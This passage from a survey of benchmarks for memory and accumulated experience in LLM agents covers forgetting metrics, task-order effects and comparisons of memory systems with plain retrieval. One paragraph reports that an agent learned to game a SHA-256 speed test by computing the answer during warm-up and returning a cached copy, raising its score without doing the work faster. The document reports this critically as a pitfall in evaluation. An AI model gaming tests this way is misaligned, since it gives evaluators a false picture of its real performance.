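However, the 0.07 gap between 0.57 and 0.64 may not be reliable, because the published run-to-run variation covers the task scores and gains of Hermes and Hermes+ but not the mechanism scores. The score also favours one way of working. If the specification calls for a saved procedure, an agent that writes the same steps in an ordinary note can lose points even though the note works. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this and want future versions to accept several valid routes.

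Changing the weight of any one part of the scoring formula by 20% barely altered the ranking of the results, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Removing the credit for expected keywords in the saved material lowered the correlation to 0.87, so the score depends noticeably on whether an agent uses the expected words.

### When experience harms

Experience can raise an agent's average score but lower its scores on particular tasks. Hermes with MiniMax-M2.7 scored lower with experience than without it in 6 of PAST-Bench's 26 scenarios, though some of these drops may be chance. A third framework, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower overall with experience.

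The drops in performance are larger in the poker domain of Continual Learning Bench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds over 120 hands without earlier experience, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. The opponent's style changes four times during the schedule, so notes about one style may have led the model to play badly against the next. With its full history in the prompt, the model won 340. Huang and Ma tested six methods of carrying experience forward with Gemini 3 Flash, and the model won less at poker with each of them than it did without earlier experience.

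In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how such harm arises in AI research and engineering tasks that take hours. They stopped each run near its midpoint and had two agents continue from the same program. One agent kept its context and notes. The other started afresh, and the researchers removed its notes and even the comments in the code. They compared only the next version that each agent saved, because a fresh agent would soon rediscover much of what it had lost.

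This comparison tests experience within a single long task, but the same failures could also happen between episodes. Six of the seven models scored 0.04 to 0.15 higher with their experience, on a scale from 0 to 1. The seventh, Kimi K2.7 Code, scored 0.01 lower on average, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10.

Experience can hurt an agent by anchoring it to a bad early result. On a cryptography task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried the stronger of two algorithms once, found it slow and gave it up. The agent that remembered this stayed with the weaker algorithm. The agent without the memory tried the stronger one again, implemented it correctly and overtook the agent that remembered. The first measurement was accurate for that attempt, but the agent had treated it as a fact about the algorithm itself.

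Li and colleagues also asked the models to write down lessons from a finished task and use them on a different one. Average scores changed by between −0.02 and +0.09, depending on the model. On one new task, Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds trying to speed up a text-comparison program by storing earlier results, a technique that had worked on the original task. This task had few repeated inputs, so checking for stored results only added work.

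An agent can also draw a lesson from a coincidence. In the sales domain of Continual Learning Bench, an agent receives a single score for 75 forecasts. After scoring 0.945, one agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and changed its forecast to almost no growth. Its next score was 0.936, so it decided it had predicted too few and forecast growth of about 16% a year. The small change in score could have come from any of the other products or from a harder year, but the agent treated it as evidence about the bed frame and overrode what it had learned about long-term demand.

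*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a false memory as a remembered belief that misleads an agent, and distinguishes three causes. The belief may rest on a spurious correlation, the environment may have changed, or new information may conflict with what the agent knew. For example, an assistant whose past conversations were mostly about mathematics may take "X" to mean a variable when the user means the social network. The past conversations were real, but they misled the assistant about how the user would speak later.

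Waiting for more evidence before storing a general rule can prevent some of these errors. Huang and Ma's system, RIKA, immediately makes available any fact that the environment directly confirmed, such as the name of a database column. It holds back a generalisation until supporting observations outnumber contradicting ones by three. In their tests, this delay reduced the share of stored claims that were harmful from 16–22%, depending on the domain, to 4–6%.

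### What a matched run cannot prove

Removing all of an agent's experience measures the net effect of everything it stored. A gain of 0.15 might come from ten useful notes, or from one excellent note and several bad ones. The comparison also can't establish whether the agent learned something that will be useful in real work, or whether it has forgotten how to do older tasks, which needs a separate measure.

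In the study of research agents, one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains was misleading. The agent concluded from an earlier task that it could return prepared results instead of doing the work. On a task about speeding up SHA-256, a standard calculation that produces a fingerprint of a file, it computed the answer during a warm-up phase and returned the saved copy when the timer started. Its best score rose by 0.62, although its calculation was no faster. The earlier experience caused the higher score by teaching the agent to exploit the test.

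Two runs can also differ by chance, even if the memory has no effect, because language-model agents behave differently from run to run. Repeating both runs many times reduces this uncertainty. A single pair of runs, or several runs with experience and only one without, can give a precise-looking number that depends heavily on luck.

An evaluator can learn more by changing one stored item at a time. In the ServiceNow example, suppose the agent has a note that laptops are listed under Hardware Assets. The evaluator could delete the note and see whether the agent again opens several wrong menus. The evaluator could also change the note to list laptops under Software and see whether the agent goes there first. If neither change affects the agent's behavior, the note probably wasn't the reason for its success. If the agent follows the false note, it is using the note, and the evaluator can also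 see how long it takes to notice the mistake.

Xue and colleagues propose deleting, replacing or corrupting stored items as a next step for PAST-Bench. Huang and Ma carried out the deletion part on three domains of Continual Learning Bench, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. They froze an agent's memory partway through a domain and split it into single claims. Then they ran later problems with the complete memory and again with one claim missing:

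effect of claim a = average score with all claims − average score without a

They repeated each comparison five times and called a claim harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below zero, meaning the agent did reliably better without the claim.

| Harmful claims by domain | Mem0 | ACE | SkillOpt | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 11.7% | 20.2% | 25.9% | 32.7% |
| Epidemiology | 13.4% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.8% |
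| Software | 12.5% | 23.1% | 28.0% | 26.0% |

Between about 12% and 33% of the claims were harmful. Chance explains only a small part of this, because the test would label about 2.5% of claims harmful even if none had any effect. More of the claims from Trace2Skill and SkillOpt misled the agent, possibly because they distil general procedures from what happened, while Mem0 stores mostly facts. Some harmful claims relied on information that the agent wouldn't have next time, some didn't fit the later problems, and others were out of date.

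If two notes describe the same route to Hardware Assets, deleting only one of them changes nothing, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing related notes together would solve this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In real use, deleting an entry can also make room for another in the search results. Huang and Ma's figures don't include this effect because they kept the rest of the retrieved text unchanged when they removed a claim.

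The tests also require many runs. Removing just one claim at a time from a memory of 100 claims, and running each of ten later problems five times per removal, takes 5,000 runs. An evaluator could reduce this number by testing only the entries that the agent read before its successful actions.

Tran and colleagues change the situation instead of the memory. They give a model the same remembered examples with different questions and check whether its internal activations change only when they should. A driving agent with experience of the United States should keep its driving skill when the question is about the United Kingdom, so its activations should stay close to those its memory normally produces. The assistant that took "X" for a variable should adapt when the topic is social media, so its activations should change. Given one false and one sound memory, the method gave the false one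 the more suspicious score 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the cause of the false memory. The method needs the model's internal activations, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide. An outside evaluator can still vary the situation and watch the agent's actions, for example by moving Hardware Assets to another menu while leaving the old note in the memory store.

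## Transfer and forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Evaluators usually average an agent's scores, or its gains over runs without experience, across a series of tasks, which hides whether the agent improved or got worse along the way. Suppose two agents each handle ten requests on a ServiceNow site and get five right, for an average of 50%. One agent fails the first five and succeeds on the last five, as a learning agent would. The other does the reverse, perhaps because its memory store has filled up with misleading notes.

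A learning slope like the one in Learn2Play Bench would tell these two agents apart, but it could miss forgetting. Suppose an agent writes a note of the route to Hardware Assets on its second request and overwrites it on its sixth. If no later request concerns hardware, the lost note won't affect the agent's scores. To detect the loss, the evaluator has to repeat the second request after the sixth.

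### Evo-Memory

A task stream is a series of tasks that an agent handles in order, keeping its memory from one task to the next. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) turned existing datasets, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and text-based household tasks, into such streams. For each task, the agent searches its memory, arranges what it finds into a prompt and answers. It then stores the task, its answer and a signal of whether the answer was correct.

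Wei and colleagues compared more than ten memory methods and added some of their own. ExpRAG puts the most similar past tasks into the prompt, along with their answers and outcomes. ReMem lets the agent choose at each point whether to reason, act or tidy its memory, for example by removing useless entries. The table gives average success rates in four interactive environments.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
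|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 24% | 27% |
| ReAct (reasoning between actions, no lasting memory) | 57% | 32% |
| ExpRAG | 63% | 46% |
| ReMem | 78% | 50% |

ReMem's rise from 24% to 78% overstates the value of memory, because ReMem also lets the agent reason between actions. Compared with ReAct, which also reasons between actions, it gained 21 points with Claude and 18 with Gemini. On single-answer questions, it gained only 4 and 6 points over the plain baseline. ReMem tended to help more on datasets whose tasks resembled one another, with correlations of 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude.

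### Independent and dependent tasks

He et al. object that Evo-Memory runs independent tasks one after another, so no task requires anything from an earlier one. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) makes the same point about several newer benchmarks, where an agent could usually still solve a later task without the earlier episodes.

Streams of independent tasks can still test whether an agent learns general lessons. A household agent never needs to know what happened in the previous house, but it can learn to open a cupboard before trying to take something out. These streams can't test whether an agent carries forward a fact that it can't get any other way, as MemoryArena's shopping tasks do. Because the tasks are independent, the evaluator can also put them in any order and run the agent on each one with an empty memory.

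In EvoLink-Bench's streams, later tasks depend on earlier ones. In some streams, a user states a rule once, such as a standard for grading evidence, and the agent must apply it to later requests that don't repeat it. Most of these rules also have a recall question, which comes a median of 19 tasks after the rule. In another stream, the agent prepares data in one task and needs the resulting files in a later one.

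*Continual Learning Exam* arranges its tasks in ladders of five levels. In one ladder, an engineer first lists the bug fixes that affect a chip, then uses the list to explain errors in one of the chip's counters. An agent that fails a level stops there, and the remaining levels count as failures. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels, but some of its failures on later levels may come from an early mistake unrelated to memory. Evaluators can avoid this by starting the agent at a later level with the files it needs.

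Chen and colleagues also separate the effect of keeping old state from the effect of learning. They run each agent with everything reset before each task, with its workspace and memory kept but learning updates off, and with updates on. With DeepSeek V4 Flash on the knowledge tasks, the agent framework Hermes averaged 66, 68 and 75 out of 100, in that order. Prime Agent averaged 62, 71 and 64, so keeping its state helped, but learning updates seem to have removed most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues did not repeat these runs and present the figures as descriptive.

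### Measuring what changes along the stream

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SeqMem-Eval, a set of measures for memory that changes over a stream of T tasks. Its equation for updating the memory M has the same form as EvoMemBench's, with one update per task, so Mₜ is the memory before the agent stores anything from task t. Elsewhere the paper describes Mₜ as the memory after task t, but the equation is the better guide, because under the other definition online accuracy would be measured on tasks whose outcomes the agent had already stored.

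Let A(x, M) be 1 if the agent solves task x with memory M, and 0 if it doesn't. Online accuracy is the share of tasks solved so far:

O(t) = [A(x₁, M₁) + … + A(xₜ, Mₜ)] / t

The usual headline score is O(T), the value at the end of the stream. The peak-to-end drop measures how far this running average has fallen from its highest point:

peak-to-end drop = highest O(t) − O(T)

Held-out accuracy tests whether the agent has learned anything that works outside the stream. The evaluator sets aside N tasks that never enter the memory and attempts them with the memory as it stands at step t:

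H(t) = [A(x′₁, Mₜ) + … + A(x′ₙ, Mₜ)] / N

Backward transfer measures how later experience affects earlier tasks. The evaluator repeats each task after k further updates and averages the change:

BWT(k) = average over t = 1, …, T − k of [A(xₜ, Mₜ₊ₖ) − A(xₜ, Mₜ)]

Forgetting compares the result after k updates with the best result on that task so far:

F(k) = average over t = 1, …, T − k of [best of A(xₜ, Mₜ), …, A(xₜ, Mₜ₊ₖ) − A(xₜ, Mₜ₊ₖ)]

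Suppose a stream has four tasks and the evaluator uses a horizon of k = 2 updates. Both averages then cover tasks 1 and 2.

| Task | First attempt | Two updates later | Change | Loss from best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right (M₁) | Wrong (M₃) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | Wrong (M₂) | Right (M₄) | +1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.5 |

Backward transfer is 0 because the improvement on task 2 cancels the loss on task 1. Forgetting is 0.5 because the agent lost one of the two abilities it had shown. An evaluator who measured only backward transfer might conclude that the later updates had no effect.

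If the agent also solves tasks 3 and 4 on the first attempt, its online accuracy is 75%. The running average was 100% after task 1, so one early success accounts for the entire 25-point peak-to-end drop. Dong and colleagues seem to avoid this problem by skipping the start of each stream, since none of their published low points falls in the first tenth.

The forgetting measure has its own bias, because it compares the last result with the best of several. An agent that answers every question by tossing a coin has no memory to lose. But with three attempts at a question, it has a 7/8 chance of being right at least once and a 1/2 chance of being right on the last attempt, so the formula gives an average forgetting of 0.375. With five attempts it gives 0.47. Backward transfer averages zero in both cases. Real agents are much more consistent than a coin, but Dong and colleagues sampled answers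 with some randomness, so part of the rise in forgetting at longer horizons may be an artefact. Repeating the same questions with an unchanged memory would show how large that part is.

### When accuracy rises but learning doesn't last

Dong and colleagues tested eight memory methods on streams of 132 to 1,170 tasks, using the models Qwen3-8B and MiniMax-M2.7. The streams covered programming, mathematics, engineering, physics, calls to software libraries, and household tasks. The simplest methods reuse the most recent or most similar past tasks. G-Memory organises past tasks and insights in a graph, and ExpeL writes general rules from successes and failures. ExpeL-MT allows up to three attempts at each task, while ExpeL-ST allows one.

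The table shows results with Qwen3-8B. The gain is the rise in online accuracy over the model without memory, in percentage points.

| Method and stream | Online accuracy (gain) | Peak-to-end drop | Held-out accuracy, with memory / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-MT, mathematics | 80.2% (+11.6) | 10.0 | 67.5% / 67.5% |
| G-Memory, library calls | 80.8% (+16.3) | 0.8 | 67.5% / 67.8% |
| G-Memory, household tasks | 62.9% (+10.0) | 24.6 | 70.8% / 75.0% |
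| ExpeL-MT, household tasks | 79.3% (+26.4) | 12.2 | 62.5% / 75.0% |
| ExpeL-MT, physics | 79.7% (+14.1) | 1.2 | 72.1% / 69.0% |

In the first four rows, memory raised accuracy within the stream by 10 to 26 points but didn't help on new tasks. Retries explain much of ExpeL's gain within the stream. On the household stream, ExpeL-ST gained only 6.4 points, compared with 26.4 for ExpeL-MT. Accuracy on the held-out household tasks fell from 75.0% to 62.5%, but there were only 24 tasks, so this is a difference of three more failures.

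The peak-to-end drop also needs care, because accuracy can fall when later tasks are harder as well as when a method forgets. With Qwen3-8B on the programming stream, six of the eight methods had their lowest running accuracy at or just before the end. Such different methods are unlikely to have all got worse at the same time, so the later problems were probably harder for this model. The published drops don't include the model without memory, which would have shown how much of the fall came from the tasks.

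Dong and colleagues also found that backward transfer was often below 5 points immediately after an update, even though the agent had just stored the same task and its feedback. At longer horizons, backward transfer usually fluctuated or shrank, while forgetting generally rose. They plot forgetting curves for Qwen3-8B but don't give a table of values.

Dong and colleagues also traced one held-out question, about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe, through the engineering stream. ExpeL-MT keeps at most 20 rules, and early in the stream up to six of them were about heat and steam. The agent answered correctly at four of the first five checkpoints. The stream then moved on to electrical engineering, new rules replaced the old ones, and the agent was wrong at all four remaining checkpoints. The search still returned relevant past problems, so they attribute the failure to the lost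 rules.

Their explanation is plausible but is based on a single question. The agent also got that question wrong at the second checkpoint, when it had the most rules about heat. Restoring the deleted rules at the end and asking the question again would have been a stronger test.

### The order of the tasks

The steam example suggests that the result can depend on which subject comes last. Dong and colleagues ran each dataset in one fixed order and list this as a limitation. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei and colleagues compared streams ordered from easy to hard with streams ordered from hard to easy. On a set of simulated science tasks, using the most recent experiences scored 48% and ExpRAG scored 37% when the easy tasks came first. When the hard tasks came first, ExpRAG scored higher, at 51% to 47%.

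*Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested whether memory helps a system predict an agent's next steps, using three task orders on six benchmarks. Without memory, accuracy varied by less than one point between orders on five benchmarks and by 1.6 points on the sixth. With memory, accuracy varied more, and on some benchmarks the best memory setting depended on task order. The best setting still beat having no memory in every order.

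In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents the same 50 tasks in two orders and ran each order three times. The agent Clin, which writes rules about causes and effects, had the best average score in one order and the worst in the other. Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark to study the effect of task order under controlled conditions.

Yang and colleagues first estimated which tasks help or harm one another. For each pair among 120 tasks, they showed a model one task as a worked example and measured whether its score on the other task rose or fell. They did this with three models and kept a label if the results from at least two agreed. The labels held up reasonably well when they combined examples. On programming tasks, 3 to 12 helpful examples raised a model's score by 9 to 14 points, and harmful ones lowered it by 10 to 16.

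Each test sequence centres on a probe, one task that the evaluator repeats throughout. The agent attempts the probe cold, works through five helpful tasks as a warm-up, and attempts it again. It then receives 100 more tasks, 70% of them either helpful or harmful to the probe, with the probe returning every 6 to 12 tasks. Only the other tasks update the agent's memory. The probe scores give three measures, where pᵢ is the score on a later attempt:

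forward transfer = average of (pᵢ − cold score)

backward transfer = average of max(0, pᵢ − score after warm-up)

forgetting = average of max(0, score after warm-up − pᵢ)

Backward transfer here counts only improvements, so it can't be negative, unlike Dong and colleagues' version. The table shows results for programming tasks, with helpful histories first and harmful ones second. All the agents use DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

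| Agent | Average score | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 70.2 / 67.7 | – | – | – |
| HippoRAG-v2 (retrieval) | 70.5 / 67.9 | 4.6 / 7.0 | 10.3 / 6.0 | 5.3 / 16.2 |
| BGE-M3 (retrieval) | 70.0 / 67.4 | 0.7 / 5.1 | 6.2 / 3.1 | 11.5 / 18.1 |
| AWM (workflows) | 65.6 / 62.0 | −4.7 / −8.4 | 5.8 / 5.4 | 8.5 / 12.5 |
| AutoSkill (skills) | 73.9 / 71.0 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 6.9 / 7.4 | 7.0 / 7.9 |

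With a harmful history, HippoRAG-v2 scores almost the same on average as with no memory, but its forgetting is 16 points. On the tool-use tasks, BGE-M3 scored 2 to 3 points higher on average than the agent without memory but got worse at the probe.

HippoRAG-v2 had more forward transfer after a harmful history (7.0) than after a helpful one (4.6) because of the warm-up, not the harmful tasks. Backward transfer minus forgetting is the average change since the warm-up, and subtracting that change from forward transfer leaves the effect of the warm-up. The warm-up added about 17 points in the harmful sequences and nothing in the helpful ones. The 100 later tasks then removed about 10 points in the harmful sequences and added 5 in the helpful ones.

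The main experiment varies both which tasks the agent sees and their order. A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of order. It uses 30 matched sets of sequences in which the same probe appears before, between and after two blocks of five tasks. When a harmful block came first and a helpful block second, seven of eight agents recovered at the final probe. When the helpful block came first, five of the eight then lost part of their gains. Yang and colleagues conclude that recent experience has more influence than older experience.

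They also tried a filter that checks retrieved material before the agent sees it, then keeps, summarises or drops it. On 20 sequences per condition, the filter reduced forgetting for all three agents, in both domains and with both kinds of history. But it lowered AutoSkill's average programming score by 2 to 3 points, so an agent can forget less and still perform worse overall.

### The mix of tasks in the stream

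An office agent may work on one application all day or switch between several. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares these situations using 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, which cover app control, function calls, web research, expert questions, software repair and customer service. In the isolated streams, the agent has a separate memory for each benchmark. In the sequential stream, it works through the benchmarks one after another with a single memory. In the interleaved stream, all 300 tasks arrive in random order.

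Yan and colleagues tested five memory methods with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using three random task orders. The table shows the average gain over the same models without memory, in percentage points.

| Method | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | +2.3 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Harness evolution | +1.9 | −0.9 | +1.0 |
| A-Mem | +1.9 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| ReasoningBank | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
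| AutoSkill | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.7 |

ACE puts its lessons directly into the prompt, so in an interleaved stream the model gets customer service advice while repairing software. With Claude Opus 4.7, ACE scored 67.0% on isolated streams and 61.9% on the interleaved stream, compared with 63.9% without memory. A-Mem, ReasoningBank and AutoSkill retrieve only entries that resemble the current task, and all three did best on the interleaved stream.

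The gains are much smaller than in Evo-Memory, and feedback may be part of the reason. Wei and colleagues told the agent whether each answer was right, while in AgentStream the agent has to judge its own work. GPT-5.4, which was the weakest of the three models when run without memory, did worse on average with memory in all three kinds of stream. Yan and colleagues suggest that its experience contained too many failures for it to learn from.

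Chance also accounts for some of the differences. The sequential stream starts with the 50 tasks from AppWorld, the app-control benchmark, in the same order as in the isolated stream and with an empty memory, so the two conditions are identical for those tasks. Across the 15 pairs of model and method, the published AppWorld averages still differ by 1.4 points on average and by up to 2.4. The average gains of 0.90 for interleaved streams and 0.75 for sequential ones are too close to support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that interleaved streams generally do better.

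### Designing a stream test

An evaluator should run every method, and the agent without memory, on the same set of task orders. The variation between orders shows whether the ranking of methods is stable, but only if the evaluator also repeats each order to measure how much of that variation is chance. When later tasks depend on earlier ones, the evaluator can't shuffle the tasks freely but can still vary what comes between them. EvoLink-Bench, for example, always places a rule before the tasks that use it and varies the number of unrelated tasks in between.

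The agent should never update its memory from the held-out tasks, and it should get the same number of attempts with memory as without. A set of 24 held-out tasks is too small to detect most differences. Testing these tasks at several points in the stream shows whether an earlier version of the memory was better than the final one, as happened in several of Dong and colleagues' streams.

These measurements take many attempts. Yang and colleagues retested all 50 tasks after each step, which takes 2,500 attempts for one run and 60,000 for four agents, two task orders and three runs. A single returning probe needs only around ten to twenty attempts per sequence, but it measures forgetting for one task at a time, so the evaluator needs many different probes.

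Published results should include how many tokens a memory method uses as well as its accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, reusing recent or similar tasks took more than four times as many tokens as the model alone, and ExpeL-MT took 7.4 times as many. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a summary of useful advice before each answer, took about 36 times as many and performed about as well as methods that used far fewer. A fair comparison would also let the model without memory use a similar number of tokens, for example on extra attempts.

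## Raw history and perfect evidence as yardsticks

Runs without earlier experience show whether an agent's past helps it, but not whether the agent needs an elaborate memory system to benefit. Suppose an agent answers 40% of questions about a ServiceNow site correctly with no records, and 70% with a memory system that condenses every episode into notes. If a plain search of the unprocessed records also gives 70%, the notes did not improve accuracy beyond what the records already provided.

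A raw-history baseline tests whether a memory system improves on the original records. The evaluator puts the past records in the prompt unchanged, or searches them with plain retrieval, and compares the result with the memory system's. In Continual Learning Bench, for example, GPT-5.4 gained about as much from its full history as from the memory system Mem0.

The oracle condition, which Wu and colleagues used with LongMemEval-V2, gives the model the right evidence directly, so any remaining errors come from how the model uses it. If the ServiceNow agent scores 85% with this evidence, a better memory could raise its 70% score by about 15 points, and the other 15 points depend on how well the model uses the evidence.

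### The Memory Tax study

*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind MemoryArena) compares eleven memory systems with plain retrieval on three benchmarks, using three models. Some of the systems store flat lists of facts or notes, some link entries in a graph, and two use models trained to manage memory.

The main benchmarks contain chats and document histories instead of agent trajectories. LongMemEval asks about chat histories of around 50 sessions. PersonaMem-v2 asks which of four replies best suits a user whose preferences appear in old chats. MINT-Eval mixes dialogues, code changes, wiki revisions and changing states, and includes many easily confused facts.

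The baseline cuts each history into passages of about 1,000 characters, mostly at turn boundaries. It searches them by keyword and by meaning, and a small model ranks the combined results by relevance. The answering model receives roughly the top half. In a two-round version, the model checks whether these passages are enough and, if not, writes a follow-up search.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3.6-27B.

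| Condition | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 9.0 | 25.6 | 3.8 |
| Whole history in the prompt | 68.4 | 45.4 | 28.7 |
| Plain retrieval, one round | 77.6 | 46.8 | 28.6 |
| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 81.4 | 48.7 | 33.1 |
| Best memory system | 79.4 | 50.2 | 33.3 |
| Median memory system | 75.0 | 46.7 | 23.5 |
| Right evidence supplied | 84.6 | 72.9 | – |

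Across all models and benchmarks, memory systems beat two-round retrieval in 9 of 99 comparisons, by at most 3.9 points. They beat one-round retrieval, which makes no extra model call, in 22 comparisons and tied it in 2. Some gaps could be due to chance, since GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 100 LongMemEval questions, each worth a full point.

To avoid handicapping the memory systems, He and colleagues raised the limit on how many entries most of them could return, which lifted HippoRAG2 from 68.2% to 78.2% on LongMemEval. They also varied the baseline's passage size, search method and models, and most versions scored within a few points of the original. Keyword search alone did worse, at 68.2%.

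The best raw-history baseline depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the three models on MINT-Eval, scored 39.7% with the whole history in its prompt, higher than with any memory system or either form of retrieval.

### Why earlier papers found larger benefits

In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with their own baseline, RAW-RAG. It retrieves the 128 passages closest in meaning to the question, and a second model picks the best 15. RAW-RAG ranked first among the memory systems in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, by 0.1 to 5.5 points. Some of the other systems' scores come from earlier papers instead of new runs.

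Many papers that introduce memory systems compare them with weak retrieval or with none. On the conversation benchmark LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, plain retrieval scored 30% in one earlier paper and 61% in another, which passed only two passages to the model. RAW-RAG reached 86% with similarly short answers. A developer who used either older figure as a baseline could report a large gain for a system that does worse than well-tuned retrieval.

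Bao and colleagues also added processing to RAW-RAG while keeping the same search models. On MemoryAgentBench, replacing the passages with extracted facts lowered the score from 48.3% to 28.7%. Adding summaries or a graph each lowered the score by almost 6 points. The version with extracted facts did especially badly on questions that require learning from labelled examples, probably because extraction broke up the examples.

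In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tested three forms of storage with three search methods on LoCoMo. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Stored form | By meaning | By keyword | Both, then reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

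Raw passages gave the highest accuracy except with keyword search. Yuan and colleagues report that the stored form changes accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, but their table shows differences of 8 to 13 points under each search method. The search method still matters more on average, with a 20-point gap between the best and the worst. Keyword search accounts for most of that gap, and the best method also uses a strong model, GPT-5.2, to sort the results.

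### Questions won and lost

An overall score hides the fact that a memory system and plain retrieval often succeed on different questions. He and colleagues call the share of questions that only the memory system answers correctly its memory benefit. The share that only one-round retrieval answers correctly is the memory tax. The difference is the system's net value:

net value = benefit − tax

The table shows three systems with Qwen3.6-27B, in percentage points. The benefits follow from the published taxes and overall scores.

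| System | Benchmark | Benefit | Tax | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | LongMemEval | 8.0 | 12.0 | −4.0 |
| MemoryOS | LongMemEval | 7.2 | 11.4 | −4.2 |
| Mem-T | LongMemEval | 8.2 | 10.8 | −2.6 |
| SimpleMem | PersonaMem-v2 | 11.1 | 11.2 | −0.1 |
| MemoryOS | PersonaMem-v2 | 18.5 | 17.1 | +1.4 |
| Mem-T | PersonaMem-v2 | 10.5 | 15.2 | −4.7 |

On PersonaMem-v2, MemoryOS and plain retrieval scored nearly the same but had different outcomes on more than a third of the questions. Some of that disagreement is probably ordinary variation, because two slightly different versions of plain retrieval would also disagree on some questions. An evaluator could estimate how much by calculating the "tax" of one retrieval version relative to another.

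Converting remarks into dated facts can help on one question and hurt on another. In one chat, a user said they had fixed a fence three weeks earlier and trimmed their goats' hooves two weeks earlier. SimpleMem dated both jobs and correctly answered which came first, while plain retrieval got it wrong. Another user described seeing goldfinches on a walk a week earlier. SimpleMem stored the walk and the sighting separately and gave the sighting the date of the conversation, so its answer about the timing was a week off.

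### Loss in writing and loss in finding

A memory system can fail because it lost a detail when it wrote an entry, or because it stored the detail and didn't return it. He and colleagues separated these failures much as Zhao and colleagues had on AMA-Bench, by having the model answer the same questions from three sources: the original passages with the evidence, the system's stored entries that match those passages, and whatever the system found by itself. This gives two differences:

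loss in writing = score with original passages − score with matching entries

loss in finding = score with matching entries − score with the system's own search

For some systems, each passage corresponds to a single entry. For the others, two language models picked the matching entries, and people settled the rare disagreements. Some evidence had no entry. On PersonaMem-v2, PlugMem had entries for 76% of the evidence passages and OpenViking for 53%.

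The way SimpleMem, OpenViking and Memory-R2 wrote memories clearly lowered their LongMemEval scores when Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, answered the questions. For instance, Memory-R2 reduced a user's remark that 500 points earn a $5 discount to a note about a "500 points discount offer". When asked how large the discount was, the model answered $1.

By contrast, MAGMA and LightMem lost little information when writing their entries. The entries that matched the original passages supported nearly as many correct answers as the passages did, and far more than the systems' own search results did. He et al. also repeated each system's search, removing the entries already returned, until it had found all the evidence. Memory systems generally found less of the evidence in the first round than plain retrieval did. Some had split one remark into several entries, some had surrounded it with unrelated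 text, and some had reworded it so that it matched the question less well.

The loss in finding also includes harm from irrelevant entries, because a system's own search returns these along with the right ones. The loss in writing can also have causes other than condensing. Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer from the best entries in each system's entire store, chosen with knowledge of the answers. On MEME, a benchmark of changing facts, the model scored 61.6% with the original evidence and 57.5% with RAW-RAG's store, although RAW-RAG doesn't condense anything. A gap of about 4 points can therefore arise from how a system splits and arranges its text.

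Comparing plain retrieval with perfect evidence also shows how much accuracy is lost when retrieval falls short. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 85% on MEME when it received the right evidence and 43% with RAW-RAG. The gap was largest on questions where a change to one fact also changes others that depend on it. The model got 82% of these right with the evidence and under 4% with RAW-RAG, which often missed some of the linked facts. GPT-4o-mini got under 2% right even with the evidence, so better search would hardly have helped it.

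### Benchmarks that keyword search can pass

A very simple search does well on some widely used memory benchmarks. For each question, He and colleagues chose the two words that were rarest in the history. Their program returned passages containing both words, then passages containing either, in random order within each group. This method scored above 50% on 6 of 15 benchmarks with Qwen3.6-27B. The table shows percentage scores for those six and three others.

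| Benchmark | Two rare words | Plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| EverMemBench-MCQ | 68.2 | 82.7 |
| LoCoMo | 58.8 | 75.3 |
| PersonaMem-v1 | 57.9 | 71.1 |
| ES-MemEval | 55.6 | 69.2 |
| MemoryAgentBench | 55.5 | 64.8 |
| HaluMem | 52.5 | 79.9 |
| LongMemEval | 46.2 | 77.6 |
| AMA-Bench | 29.0 | 48.4 |
| MINT-Eval | 20.4 | 28.6 |

Many questions on the first six benchmarks presumably share unusual words with the passages that answer them. Such questions test a real need, since people often ask about a name or place they mentioned before. But they leave little for an elaborate system to improve, so small losses in storing and retrieving memories can easily outweigh its benefits. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also raise some of the benchmark scores.

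Scores were much lower on AMA-Bench, whose questions concern agent trajectories. A low score doesn't prove that better memory would help, because the questions may be hard even with the right evidence. The oracle condition tests this by giving the model that evidence. On PersonaMem-v2, Qwen3.6-27B scored 26 points higher with the evidence than with one round of retrieval, so a better memory system could help a lot. On LongMemEval, the difference was only 7 points.

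### Memory of past task attempts

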